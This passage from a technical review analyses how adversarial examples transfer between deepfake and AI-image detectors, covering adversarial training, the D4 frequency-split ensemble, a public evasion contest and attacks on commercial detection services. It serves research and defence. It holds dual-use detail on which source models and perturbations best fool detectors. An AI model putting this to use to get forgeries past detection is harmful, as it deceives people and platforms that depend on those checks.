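None of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The intervals for the margin attack are wide enough to be consistent with a sizeable advantage, particularly in the last row. Individual detectors could also be unusually good sources even if no group is. But the results give an attacker no reason to prefer, for instance, transformers over convolutional networks. A source's similarity to the target mattered more than its type.

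### The best of many sources

An average over all sources describes an attacker who picks one detector at random and tries once. Mamede and colleagues also calculated what an attacker could achieve with many sources and a way of knowing which one would work. This calculation, which they call an oracle, counts a success for each fake if at least one of the altered versions made on the permitted sources fools the target.

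One version of the comparison permits all 59 other detectors as sources for each target. The strict version excludes any source that has the same backbone as the target or whose training data include all of the target's training fakes. This leaves 30 sources for a target trained on one kind of fake and 40 for a target trained on all four.

| Mean success rate | AutoAttack | Margin attack with averaging | Either attack |
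|---|---|---|---|
| One source, averaged over all sources | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best of all 59 sources | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| Best source under the strict rules | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

With all 59 sources and both attacks, even the most resistant target missed 63.06% of the fakes it had originally caught. A low average transfer rate is poor evidence that a detector is robust, because most of the fakes it catches may have some altered version that gets through. Under the strict rules, AutoAttack's success rate fell by about two-thirds, as expected given its dependence on a shared backbone, while the margin attack's fell by less than a third.

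Some of this increase comes from having more attempts. If 30 sources each fooled a target 10% of the time, and their successes were unrelated, at least one would succeed on 96% of the images. The margin attack's 62.59% is well below that, which suggests that different sources tended to succeed on the same images. Katzir and Elovici found a similar pattern with digits.

The 64.48% is an upper bound for an attacker limited to these sources and attacks. Under the strict rules there are 60 or 80 altered versions of each fake, and the attacker cannot tell from the images which ones will fool the target. Finding out requires submitting them and seeing the verdicts, so the attacker needs access to the target. If the attacker can submit only one version, the expected success rate is the average over the permitted sources rather than the oracle's 64.48%. The bound also applies only to this collection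 of detectors, and an attacker with more sources or a stronger attack could exceed it.

The strict rules still allow the source and target to have the same pretraining, which gave the largest gain for the margin attack. Half of the permitted sources have the target's pretraining. A source may also have trained on some, but not all, of the target's fakes. Mamede and colleagues allow this because a real developer might combine public and private data. They do not report a success rate for sources that also differ from the target in pretraining, but that rate could not exceed 64.48%, because there would be fewer sources to choose from.

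## Defence experiments: adversarial training and detectors built to differ

If adversarial examples transfer because detectors share weaknesses, transfer should fall when a defence removes those weaknesses or stops detectors from sharing them. Serrano and colleagues tried to remove the weaknesses by training detectors on adversarial examples. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector made of several networks, each given a different part of the information in an image, which is meant to stop the networks from sharing weaknesses.

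### Transfer between five similar detectors

Serrano and colleagues trained five detectors on FaceForensics++ and attacked them with three methods, using a perturbation budget of 9/255. FGSM changes the image in a single step along the gradient, and PGD takes several steps. FPBA, designed to fool detectors of AI-generated images, also works on the image's frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that make it up. The table shows success rates before any defence.

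| Attacked images | Detector tested | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | The source itself | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | The other four | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Celeb-DF | The source itself | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Celeb-DF | The other four | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

PGD's rate of 89.8% on other detectors is far above the averages of 7.21% and 19.52% that Mamede and colleagues found among sixty detectors. The main reason is probably that the five detectors are so alike.

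Yan and colleagues' DeepfakeBench lists an Xception backbone for four of the five detectors: Xception itself, UCF, SPSL and SRM. It lists the fifth, RECCE, as having a specially designed network, but *SoK* (2024), a survey of deepfake detectors, lists it as built on XceptionNet. At least 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of detectors therefore share a backbone, and perhaps all 20 do. The detectors differ mainly in what surrounds the backbone. For example, SPSL and SRM add frequency information, and UCF tries to separate the traces common to all forgeries from those of a single method. All five learned from the same videos with the same augmentation.

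No two of the sixty detectors had the same backbone, pretraining and training fakes, but the results give a rough estimate of the transfer rate for a pair that shares all three. For the margin attack, the average of 19.52% and the gains from sharing each property imply a rate of about 3.5% for pairs that share none. Adding the three gains (13.48, 21.25 and 19.03 points) to that rate gives an estimate of about 57% for a pair that shares all three. The same calculation for AutoAttack gives about 34%.

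This assumes that the gains add up, which may not be true, but 57% is close to the cross-model rates for FGSM and FPBA. PGD's 89.8% is still much higher, possibly because PGD keeps changing the input until its last step, whereas the margin attack stops once it is well past the source model's boundary.

Serrano and colleagues took their framework from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), which sorts attacks by whether the attacker's data, architecture and class balance match the target's. That paper tested image classifiers on tasks such as telling cats from dogs, and the attacks transferred much less well between different architectures (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG) than between networks with the same architecture. This also suggests that Serrano and colleagues would have found lower transfer rates with a more varied set of detectors.

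### Errors made before the attack

The success rates that Serrano and colleagues report include errors the target would have made anyway. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* avoided this by attacking only images that the model had classified correctly.

Suppose a detector misclassifies a fraction e of the images before the attack, and they stay misclassified after it. If the attack flips a fraction q of the rest, the reported rate is e + (1 − e)q. Serrano and colleagues do not report e, but we can estimate it roughly from the AUC. If the scores for real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 95.4% corresponds to an error rate of about 12% at the best threshold, and an AUC of 79.8% to about 28%.

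| Attack on other detectors | FaceForensics++, reported | FaceForensics++, estimated q | Celeb-DF, reported | Celeb-DF, estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.8% | 88% | 66.7% | 54% |
| FGSM | 56.5% | 51% | 49.2% | 29% |
| FPBA | 59.9% | 54% | 51.5% | 33% |

The counting rule therefore explains very little of the gap between the two studies on FaceForensics++. It matters much more on Celeb-DF, where it may account for a third or more of the reported success of FGSM and FPBA.

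Another problem with the Celeb-DF results is that Serrano and colleagues call them cross-dataset, although only the attacked images came from Celeb-DF. The source and target detectors had all trained on FaceForensics++, so the results can't be used to measure how much transfer falls when training data differs. Testing an attack on the undefended detector used to create it should be an ordinary white-box attack, which almost always succeeds with PGD. Yet these attacks succeeded only 65.1% of the time, slightly less than the 66.7% against other detectors. Serrano and colleagues do not explain this.

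### Training on adversarial examples

Serrano and colleagues then retrained the detectors from scratch on 80% unaltered images and 20% adversarial ones, following *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025). Depending on the version, each detector's adversarial examples came from an undefended detector of the same design or from several designs. The table shows success rates averaged over the three attacks.

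| Adversarial examples used in training | Same design, FaceForensics++ | Other designs, FaceForensics++ | Same design, Celeb-DF | Other designs, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM, own design | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, several designs | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
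| FPBA, own design | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, several designs | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three attacks, own design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The results on FaceForensics++ suggest that the detectors' weaknesses are partly shared. Training a detector on all three attacks from its own design reduced the attack success rate to 1.1% for examples from that design and 20.1% for examples from other designs, so the protection carried over, but not fully. Adding examples from other designs to the training nearly closed this gap, with success rates of 5.2% and 6.2% respectively.

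Adversarial training gave little protection on Celeb-DF. Training on PGD examples from several designs cut the success rate of cross-model attacks from 68.7% to 14.4% on FaceForensics++, but only from 55.8% to 54.1% on Celeb-DF. On Celeb-DF, four of the eight kinds of training in the table made detectors more vulnerable to attacks from other designs, and six made them more vulnerable to attacks from their own design. Yet adversarial training slightly improved AUC on unaltered Celeb-DF images, from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. Retraining may have shifted the scores so that the detectors ranked the images better but made more errors at a fixed threshold. These extra errors would count as successful attacks.

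Even the improvements on FaceForensics++ may not hold against a determined attacker. The test examples came from the same undefended detectors that apparently supplied the training examples, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar or defended sources. Serrano and colleagues describe the 1.1% result as white-box, but the attacker had the detector as it was before adversarial training. On ImageNet, Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained targets were much easier to fool with examples from adversarially trained sources than with examples from ordinary ones.

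The protection was also specific to the attack used in training. After training on PGD examples from their own design, the detectors misclassified 0.1% of images attacked with PGD, but 31.1% of those attacked with FGSM and 29.5% with FPBA.

The 0.1% is suspiciously low. These detectors had an average AUC of 95.5% on unaltered images, so their error rates for real and fake images must add up to at least 4.5%. They were therefore better at classifying attacked images than unaltered ones. The perturbation itself could have revealed the true label. The attack pushes real faces towards "fake" and fake faces towards "real", so a detector that recognises the direction can work out which label is correct. Part of the apparent robustness may come from learning this signal instead of better evidence of forgery.

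In a related explanation, Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors failed on Celeb-DF because they overfitted to the perturbations in their training data. Their tests with one attack left out of training support this. In cross-model tests on FaceForensics++, training on the other two attacks still reduced the omitted attack's success to between 38.9% and 39.9%. On Celeb-DF, the omitted attack succeeded more often against the adversarially trained detectors than against undefended ones in all six comparisons. For example, FPBA's cross-model success rate rose from 51.5% to 66.2%.

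### Why the mitigation rates disagree with the success rates

The paper also reports an attack mitigation rate, the percentage by which adversarial training reduces the success rate:

**mitigation = (success before − success after) / success before**

Training on PGD examples from several designs is reported to reduce attack success across designs by 18.9% on Celeb-DF. That figure compares PGD's own success rate before the defence, 66.7%, with the average over all three attacks after it, 54.1%. The average before the defence was 55.8%, so the reduction in the average is only 3.0%. The reported method overstates the benefit of training on PGD examples because PGD is the strongest attack, and understates the benefit of training on FGSM or FPBA examples because those attacks have below-average success rates.

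The table recalculates the cross-model rates on Celeb-DF with the average over all three attacks in both places.

| Adversarial examples used in training | Reported mitigation | Recalculated mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, own design | 10.2% | −7.3% |
| PGD, several designs | 18.9% | 3.0% |
| FGSM, own design | −34.1% | −18.3% |
| FGSM, several designs | −13.2% | 0.2% |
| FPBA, own design | −0.4% | 7.3% |
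| FPBA, several designs | 5.1% | 12.4% |

The recalculation changes which defence looks best. Training on FPBA examples from several designs gave the largest improvement, and training on PGD examples from a detector's own design made the detector more vulnerable. Two of the paper's mitigation rates for training on all three attacks seem to be simple errors. One is the 2.0% mitigation reported for examples from several designs, where attack success rose from 55.8% to 57.0%.

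### When adversarial training fails completely

In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) got much worse results with detectors of wholly AI-generated images. Several methods of adversarial training left every detector they tried at about 50% accuracy or below, no better than guessing. A ResNet-50 trained to tell dogs from cats did not fail like this. They attribute the failure to a trade-off in which learning from attacked images often leaves a detector's internal features with much less information about whether unaltered images are real or fake.

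The detectors trained by Serrano and colleagues may have avoided collapse because their adversarial training was milder. Only a fifth of their training images were adversarial, and these were made against fixed, undefended detectors. Standard adversarial training keeps making new examples against the network as it learns, and these are harder to classify correctly. Even that doesn't always cause collapse, since Hooda and colleagues adversarially trained detectors of AI-generated images that still worked well on unaltered images.

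### D4: giving each network different frequencies

D4 is a detector for images generated by diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise. It relies on traces that these models leave throughout an image's frequencies. Hooda and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect fakes well from a random 6% of the frequency components, while a similar share of the pixels was much less useful.

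Detection works as follows:

1. A discrete cosine transform converts the image into frequency components, each of which measures how much of a particular wave pattern the image contains.
2. The components are divided among four networks, so that no two networks share any. Hooda and colleagues first ranked the components by how much an attack exploits them, then dealt them out in turn so that no network would be an easy target.
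3. Each network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, classifies the image from its own components, with all the others set to zero.
4. The networks vote. Under the strictest rule, the image counts as fake if any network labels it fake, so an attacker has to fool all four.

This makes the gradient alignment between any two networks exactly zero. Let Tᵢ be the matrix that extracts network i's components from the image, and let hᵢ be the gradient of the network's loss with respect to those components. By the chain rule, network i's input gradient is Tᵢᵀhᵢ, so the dot product of the input gradients of networks i and j is hᵢᵀTᵢTⱼᵀhⱼ. The wave patterns are perpendicular and the two networks have none in common, so TᵢTⱼᵀ = 0 and the dot product is zero.

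Perpendicular gradients did not prevent transfer in the ensembles that Yang and colleagues studied, but D4 separates its networks more strongly. A perturbation made only of network i's wave patterns, however large, does not change network j's input, apart from small effects when pixel values are rounded or clipped. An attacker can still fool both networks, but only with a perturbation that contains patterns from both.

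### Fewer directions that fool every network

Hooda and colleagues measure the benefit by extending the method that Tramèr and colleagues used to count adversarial directions. As before, γ is the increase in loss needed to change a label, ε is the maximum length of the perturbation and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. One network has at most ε²‖g‖²/γ² perpendicular directions that fool it. If n networks are equally robust and the attacker must fool them all, the number falls to:

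**k = ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²)**

With γ = 2, ε = 1 and ‖g‖ = 8, a single network has 16 such directions, and four networks have only 4 in common. The shortest perturbation that fools one network has length 0.25. Fooling all four requires moving 0.25 in each of four perpendicular directions, a total length of 0.5 by Pythagoras' theorem. Splitting the frequencies four ways therefore only doubles the perturbation an attacker needs, and doubling it again would take 16 networks.

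The paper also gives an upper limit on the number of shared directions for networks that are not equally robust, but the actual number can be lower. Suppose one network has a gradient of length 8 and the other a gradient of length 1, with γ = 2 and ε = 1 as before. The limit is 4, but the networks share no directions, because the second network's loss can rise by at most 1, which is less than γ.

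The proof does not support the further claim that the number of directions falls by a factor of n² when the limit applies to each input value separately. If each frequency component has its own limit, the attacker can use the full allowance on every network's components at once, so splitting the components between networks gives no protection. If the limit applies to each pixel, as in most deepfake studies, the proof fails because it assumes that the networks depend on separate input values, but every pixel contributes to every network's frequencies.

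### How D4 performed

Hooda and colleagues tested D4 with six attacks that repeatedly query the detector and adjust the image based on its outputs. Each attack could make 50,000 queries and add a perturbation with a length of up to 10, the same length as a change of about 6.6/255 to every colour value. The table shows results for 100 fake images of bedrooms. SurFree was the strongest attack on D4. Average precision, measured before any attack, shows how well a detector ranks fake images above real ones.

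| Detector | Average precision | SurFree success | Success of the other five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet: three architectures | 100% | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| ARDD-AT: three architectures, adversarially trained | 100% | 91% | 18% to 97% |
| One network with all frequencies, adversarially trained | 98% | 93% | 6% to 53% |
| D4: four networks with separate frequencies, adversarially trained | 93% | 28% | 0% to 8% |

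EnsembleDet and ARDD-AT make their networks differ by using different architectures, but every network receives the whole image. Each was easy to fool with at least one attack, so mixing architectures did not give enough protection by itself.

Comparing the last two rows gives the best evidence that splitting the frequencies helps, because both detectors use adversarial training. But D4 also has four networks instead of one, and Hooda and colleagues did not test four networks that each receive all the frequencies. Some of the fall from 93% to 28% may therefore come from having more networks.

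The improvement extended to other kinds of image. On images of bedrooms from two other diffusion models, the strongest attack succeeded 15% of the time for one model and 0% for the other. When detectors trained only on bedrooms classified images of faces, SurFree succeeded between 0% and 28% of the time, depending on the diffusion model. However, D4 trained on one diffusion model detected fakes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, poorly, with an average precision of 59% to 67%.

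D4 also depends on every part of the spectrum containing useful evidence. Hooda and colleagues know of no such redundancy in CIFAR-10. When they attacked a four-network version of D4 on that dataset, with full access to the model, its accuracy was 59.8% at a perturbation limit of 1/255, 1.2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. They leave defending deepfake detectors against white-box attacks to future work.

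More importantly for transfer, all six attacks on D4 relied on its outputs, and none used adversarial examples made on another detector. Such examples could be a serious threat. D4's networks use separate frequencies, which stops them from sharing adversarial examples with one another. But an attacker's own detector would normally use the whole image, so perturbations made on it could contain patterns from all four of D4's frequency groups.

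### Attacks on frequency-based detectors

Later attacks on other detectors suggest ways around the defence. *Evasion Attack on Deepfake Detection via DCT Trace Manipulation* describes a white-box attack on detectors that use the same transform as D4. The attack adjusts a fake image's frequency statistics to match those of real images. *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (2023) also makes fakes statistically more like real images, and its adversarial examples transferred from a pixel-based ResNet to two frequency-based detectors.

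Neither attack was tried on D4, but both change the evidence that its networks rely on. An attack that makes the whole spectrum look real could fool all four networks, even though they share no components. D4 did withstand a simpler attack of this kind, keeping an average precision of 92% when telltale peaks were removed from the spectrum.

A shared method can also be enough for adversarial examples to transfer between detectors. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three detectors that measure how much an image changes when it passes through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. These detectors need no training on real and fake images, but adversarial examples still transferred between them because they all depend on the same measurement.

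### Hardening detectors or making them differ

Adversarial training makes each detector harder to fool, but it does not stop detectors from sharing weaknesses and may increase the overlap. Among ImageNet classifiers, adversarially trained networks overlapped more in which pixels they were sensitive to than ordinary networks did. If deepfake detectors behave similarly, widespread adversarial training would give attackers a reason to use adversarially trained source models too.

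Building detectors to differ directly targets the features they share, but leaves each one with less evidence. D4's average precision fell from 98% to 93% when four networks divided the frequencies between them, and the loss would probably be greater for forgeries that leave fewer traces. A face swap, for example, may alter only part of a picture, whereas the fakes in D4's experiments were entirely synthetic.

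D4 combines the two strategies, and its results suggest that splitting the frequencies among its networks adds protection that adversarial training alone does not. The missing test is a transfer attack from an adversarially trained detector that uses all the frequencies. It would show whether D4's networks are still hard to fool together when the attack comes from a model that isn't limited to one network's share.

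## Whole-image detectors, a public contest and commercial services

D4 takes the whole image as input, as do many other detectors of wholly AI-generated pictures. These detectors don't crop out faces, so differences in face cropping can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between some of them and not others.

### A transfer attack with a very small budget

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues had trained to recognise generated images. As the source, they trained a weaker classifier, a ResNet-18. Their adversarial examples changed no colour value by more than 1/255, but lowered the source's AUC from 0.85 to 0.003 and the target's from 0.96 to 0.22. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. At 0.22, the target usually gave an altered fake a lower "fake" score than a real image.

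The source was smaller than the target and had no ImageNet pretraining. But both networks learned from fakes made by the same image generator, ProGAN, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between detectors trained on fakes from different generators. Carlini and Farid attribute the transfer to similar decision boundaries, citing Liu and colleagues, but they don't measure those boundaries.

The target was also unusually fragile. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real images, a white-box perturbation of length 0.02 was enough to get half of the fakes past it. Spread evenly over the image, that is about a hundredth of one brightness step per colour value, so small that rounding the pixels to save the file removes it. An ImageNet classifier with the same architecture needed a perturbation over 16 times as long. (Later in the paper, the ratio is given as roughly 10.)

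This fragility makes transfer much easier. Changing every colour value by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.52, 76 times 0.02. By the gradient formula, a transferred perturbation of that length would need a cosine of only about 0.013 to have the same effect on the target. The actual attack changed only some of the pixels. If it changed a tenth of them, the length would be 0.48 and the cosine needed would be about 0.04. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between ordinary ImageNet networks, so the attack could have transferred even if the two detectors had little in common.

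The two networks may also have shared a specific flaw. When Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations that fooled Wang's detector, they found a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8-pixel blocks used in JPEG compression. They suspected that the training data contained a JPEG artefact, but had not confirmed it. If it did, both networks could have learned to use the artefact as a sign that an image was real or fake.

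### Transfer between families of detectors

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with seven detectors of AI-generated images. Three use CLIP, two are closely related ResNets, one is a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network), and one is a modified ResNet that evaluates patches of 9 by 9 pixels. To attack the detectors, the researchers perturbed 1,000 real images and 4,000 fakes from four image generators.

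They measured success by the percentage fall in the target's AUC, which isn't comparable with the share of images that fool a detector. For a target whose AUC starts near 1, a fall of 50% means it does no better than chance, and a fall of 100% means it ranks every real image as more likely to be fake than every fake. The table gives the falls at a budget of 16/255, with each detector named after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

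| Source | Chen CLIP | Koutlis CLIP | Ojha CLIP | Corvi ResNet | Wang ResNet | Chen ConvNeXt | Cavia patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen CLIP | 100% | 95.4% | 91.6% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Koutlis CLIP | 89.3% | 93.7% | 77.6% | 4.4% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 31.8% |
| Ojha CLIP | 95.3% | 92.4% | 100% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 21.6% | 28.6% |
| Corvi ResNet | 7.5% | 41.4% | 9.9% | 100% | 99.3% | 90.8% | 59.4% |
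| Wang ResNet | 2.2% | 35.2% | 7.3% | 93.3% | 100% | 65.9% | 56.5% |
| Chen ConvNeXt | 17.0% | 26.9% | 3.4% | 7.7% | 3.6% | 96.9% | 34.5% |
| Cavia patches | 0.6% | 18.5% | 4.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 100% |
| The six other detectors together | 97.6% | 94.3% | 86.5% | 87.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% | 54.7% |

Transfer from a single source model depended largely on the network family. Attacks transferred strongly among the three CLIP detectors and between the two ResNets, but examples made on the CLIP detectors hardly affected the ResNets. Even with a larger perturbation budget of 32/255, the CLIP detectors' examples lowered the ResNets' AUC by at most 8.5%.

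All three CLIP detectors build on a pretrained CLIP network, so they share more than a similar architecture. Of the three, only Ojha's was trained on the same collection of images as the two ResNets. Yet examples made against Ojha's detector transferred to the other CLIP detectors and not to the ResNets, so shared pretraining seems to have mattered more than shared training images. This agrees with the controlled comparison of sixty detectors, where shared pretraining gave the largest gain for the margin attack. The ResNet results are harder to interpret because the two ResNets share both a design and training data.

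Model family doesn't explain all the results in the table. Adversarial examples made on the two ResNets lowered the ConvNeXt detector's AUC by 90.8% and 65.9%, but examples made on the ConvNeXt detector lowered the ResNets' AUC by only 7.7% and 3.6%.

Preprocessing doesn't explain the pattern either. The ConvNeXt and CLIP detectors crop the image to its central 224 by 224 pixels, while the ResNets use all 256 by 256. If matching preprocessing were the main influence, the ConvNeXt detector should have been more vulnerable to examples from the CLIP detectors than to examples from the ResNets, but it was less vulnerable. However, cropping is a mild difference, since it doesn't rescale the perturbation.

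### Several sources at once

The last row of the table shows the results when each example was made using every detector except the target. This attack worked well on every target, including the ResNets. The average fall in AUC was 70.6% at a budget of 8/255, 81.7% at 16/255 and 88.7% at 32/255. In a separate test, random noise at these budgets caused average falls of only 9.8% to 15.9%.

These averages probably overstate how well the attack works on an unfamiliar detector, because five of the seven targets were closely related to one of the source detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues also used all seven detectors to make adversarial examples and tested them on five independently developed detectors. At 16/255, the AUC of three fell by 20.0% to 24.9%, and that of the other two fell by 62.9% and 81.1%. The researchers then built four simple detectors on other pretrained networks, and the AUC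 of these detectors fell by 12.6% to 27.7%. The smallest of these falls is within the range that noise caused in the original seven detectors.

Resizing can also disrupt attacks on whole-image detectors, though the effect depends on the target. Before resizing, the attack lowered the AUC of Chen's CLIP detector by 97.6% and that of Corvi's ResNet by 87.0%. After the researchers shrank the attacked images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again, the reductions were 4.4% for Chen's detector and 60.9% for Corvi's. However, shrinking an image this much also discards most of its content.

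### Detectors that reconstruct the image

Two studies from 2026 report that adversarial examples transfer well between detectors that measure how much an image changes when all or part of an image generator reconstructs it. A generator usually reproduces its own images more accurately than real photographs.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, tested three such methods. DIRE compares the pixels before and after reconstruction, LaRE² measures errors in a compressed version of the image, and AEROBLADE uses only the generator's autoencoder. The researchers prepared a version of each method for each of four generators and attacked them with a budget of 8/255. White-box attacks reduced accuracy to nearly zero. When the source and target used different methods, the target's average accuracy was between 49.27% and 52.04%, depending on the pair of methods. (These averages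 include some pairs prepared with images from the same generator.)

Jiang and colleagues report that when accuracy was 50%, the target had typically given every image the same label. Half of their test images were real and half were fake, so a detector that always gives one answer is right half the time. The 50% figure could be misread as the attack having worked on half of the images. The table shows three ways to reach 50%, for a detector that made no errors before the attack.

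| Labels after the attack | Accuracy | Success on fakes | Success on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image "real" | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Every image "fake" | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Half of each class wrong | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, the detector accepts every forgery. In the second, it rejects every forgery but is useless because it also rejects every genuine photograph.

AEROBLADE's accuracy was 50.00% for every generator, which supports the one-label explanation. To find each detector's default label, the researchers tested it on images of pure noise. AEROBLADE labelled them all "real", while DIRE, when trained on images from the generator ADM, labelled them all "fake". Attacked photographs may not have the same effect as pure noise, but AEROBLADE's result makes sense because it treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of a real photograph, so any pattern that the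 autoencoder can't reproduce pushes an image towards "real".

Demchenko and colleagues attacked this measurement by making fakes harder to reconstruct. They tested AEROBLADE and two related detectors on 300 altered fakes and 100 unaltered real images. With a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUC of all three detectors fell to 0.5 or below. The attack also worked when the detectors used a different autoencoder from the attacker's. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an AUC of 0.5 is clearer evidence of failure than an accuracy of 50%.

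One of these detectors, RDD, can also measure how well a diffusion model removes noise from the compressed image. In a test on 100 fakes, this measurement became more reliable as the perturbation grew, and adding it to RDD's score weakened the attack. The perturbation hid one sign of forgery but strengthened another, much as some filters made on CADDM improved SBI's results. Even closely related detectors may respond differently if they don't rely on exactly the same evidence.

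Jiang and colleagues also suggest that attacks transfer between versions of one method because the versions have similar decision boundaries. Their evidence is that a detector trained on one generator's images often recognises another's. But DIRE generalised much less well, doing poorly on unfamiliar generators such as FLUX, and attacks still transferred between its versions. The versions' dependence on the same fragile measurement is a better explanation.

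### Uneven transfer without face crops

Attacks transferred at least as unevenly between the whole-image detectors in *RAID* as between the four face-based detectors that Neekhara and colleagues tested. Some attacks barely changed the target's AUC, while others almost completely reversed its ranking of real and fake images. None of the *RAID* detectors cropped faces, so transfer can be uneven even without differences in face cropping.

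These studies can't show how much face cropping reduces transfer, because they differ from the studies of face-based detectors in training data, backbones, perturbation budgets and measures of success. Carlini and Farid, for instance, achieved strong transfer with a budget of 1/255, but against one very sensitive target trained on the same kind of fakes as the source. A fair comparison would test the same networks with matching and mismatched face crops, as Croft and colleagues did for face recognition.

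### A contest with two hidden detectors

In most transfer studies, the researchers who design the attack also choose the target. A contest at the 2025 ACM Multimedia conference, IPLab's *AADD-2025* (2025), removed that choice for half of its detectors. It invited teams to alter fake images so that detectors would classify them as real, while keeping the images close to the originals.

Teams received two detectors, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and 1,403 fakes from a range of image generators. The final evaluation added two hidden detectors: a ViT-B/16, which is a vision transformer, and a DenseNet-121 that takes as input the strengths of an image's frequency components instead of its pixels.

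For each detector that labelled it "real", an altered image scored points equal to its structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM measures how closely the altered image resembles the original, and is 1 if they are identical. The maximum score was therefore 5,612, including 2,806 from the two known detectors.

IPLab's *1st Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2025) lists the top three teams. A team from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences won first place. Its paper, *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), describes a method that alters images with a diffusion model. The second- and third-place teams published their per-detector results in *MIG-COW* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) and *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025).

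| | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (known) | 99.93% | 98.57% |
| DenseNet-121 (known) | 99.93% | 98.00% |
| ViT-B/16 (hidden) | 1.50% | 3.21% |
| DenseNet-121 on frequencies (hidden) | 9.70% | 3.85% |
| Average SSIM | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Score | 2,709 | 2,679 |

Both teams fooled the known detectors almost every time and the hidden ones rarely. The third-placed team scored 2,589 points against the known detectors and only 90 against the hidden ones. Some of the fakes that fooled the hidden detectors may have done so even without the attack.

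### Why the contest attacks transferred poorly

Both teams had expected a transformer and included one among their source models. Göller and colleagues trained their own ViT-B/16, which was also the hidden detector's architecture, but only 45 of their 1,403 images fooled that detector.

Seo and colleagues used a publicly available ViT-B/16 that recognised only about 70% of the contest's unaltered fakes. After the contest, they found that leaving this model out would have raised their success rate on the hidden transformer from 1.50% to 3.50%, and their score from 2,709 to 2,747. They conclude that a source must behave like the target, not just share its architecture. This is consistent with the sixty-detector comparison, in which much of the apparent advantage of a shared backbone depended on shared starting weights.

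The hidden DenseNet also shared an architecture with a known detector, but took frequencies as input instead of pixels. Göller and colleagues suggest that this difference and differences in the real faces used for training weakened transfer. The contest results can't separate these possible causes, because the two DenseNets differed in both weights and inputs.

The scoring rule also discouraged larger perturbations, which usually transfer better. Suppose an image with an SSIM of 0.95 fools both known detectors and neither hidden one, for a score of 1.9. A stronger perturbation that lowers the SSIM to 0.85 would cut the score to 1.7. To make up the loss, it would have to fool each hidden detector about 12% of the time, which is more than either team achieved.

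Göller and colleagues, who placed third, kept the perturbations faint on the 710 low-resolution images, which had an average SSIM of 0.997. They allowed stronger perturbations on the 693 high-resolution images, which had an average SSIM of 0.869. Their success rate on the hidden detectors was 1.8% for the low-resolution images and 5.3% for the high-resolution ones.

The stronger perturbations gained the team about 63 points on the hidden detectors. But the lower SSIM lost it about 173 points on the known detectors, assuming that fainter perturbations would have fooled them just as often. The comparison is rough because the team used a different attack for each set of images. Even so, an attacker who didn't care about image quality might achieve higher transfer rates than the low ones seen in the contest.

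According to IPLab's *ACM AADD Challenge 2026*, the 2025 contest showed that leading detectors are still vulnerable under controlled conditions. The second- and third-placed teams' results support this for detectors the attacker has access to, but provide much less support for hidden ones. The 2026 contest adds compression and processing similar to social media's, which should make it a better test of whether perturbations survive outside the laboratory.

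### Commercial services

*AVA* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the deepfake detection services of Baidu and Tencent on 1,000 fully synthetic faces and 1,000 fakes from FaceForensics++. The attack changed features of the face, such as skin tone, hairstyle or how far the mouth was open, instead of adding noise to the pixels. More than 96% of the altered images passed as real on both services.

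The attack queried each service many times and used the returned scores to choose further changes. It was not a transfer attack, so the result doesn't show whether an example made on another detector would work. Meng and colleagues compared it with two earlier attacks that also had no access to the detectors' parameters, including a query-based attack by Hussain and colleagues that changes pixels. Both earlier attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time on the FaceForensics++ images.

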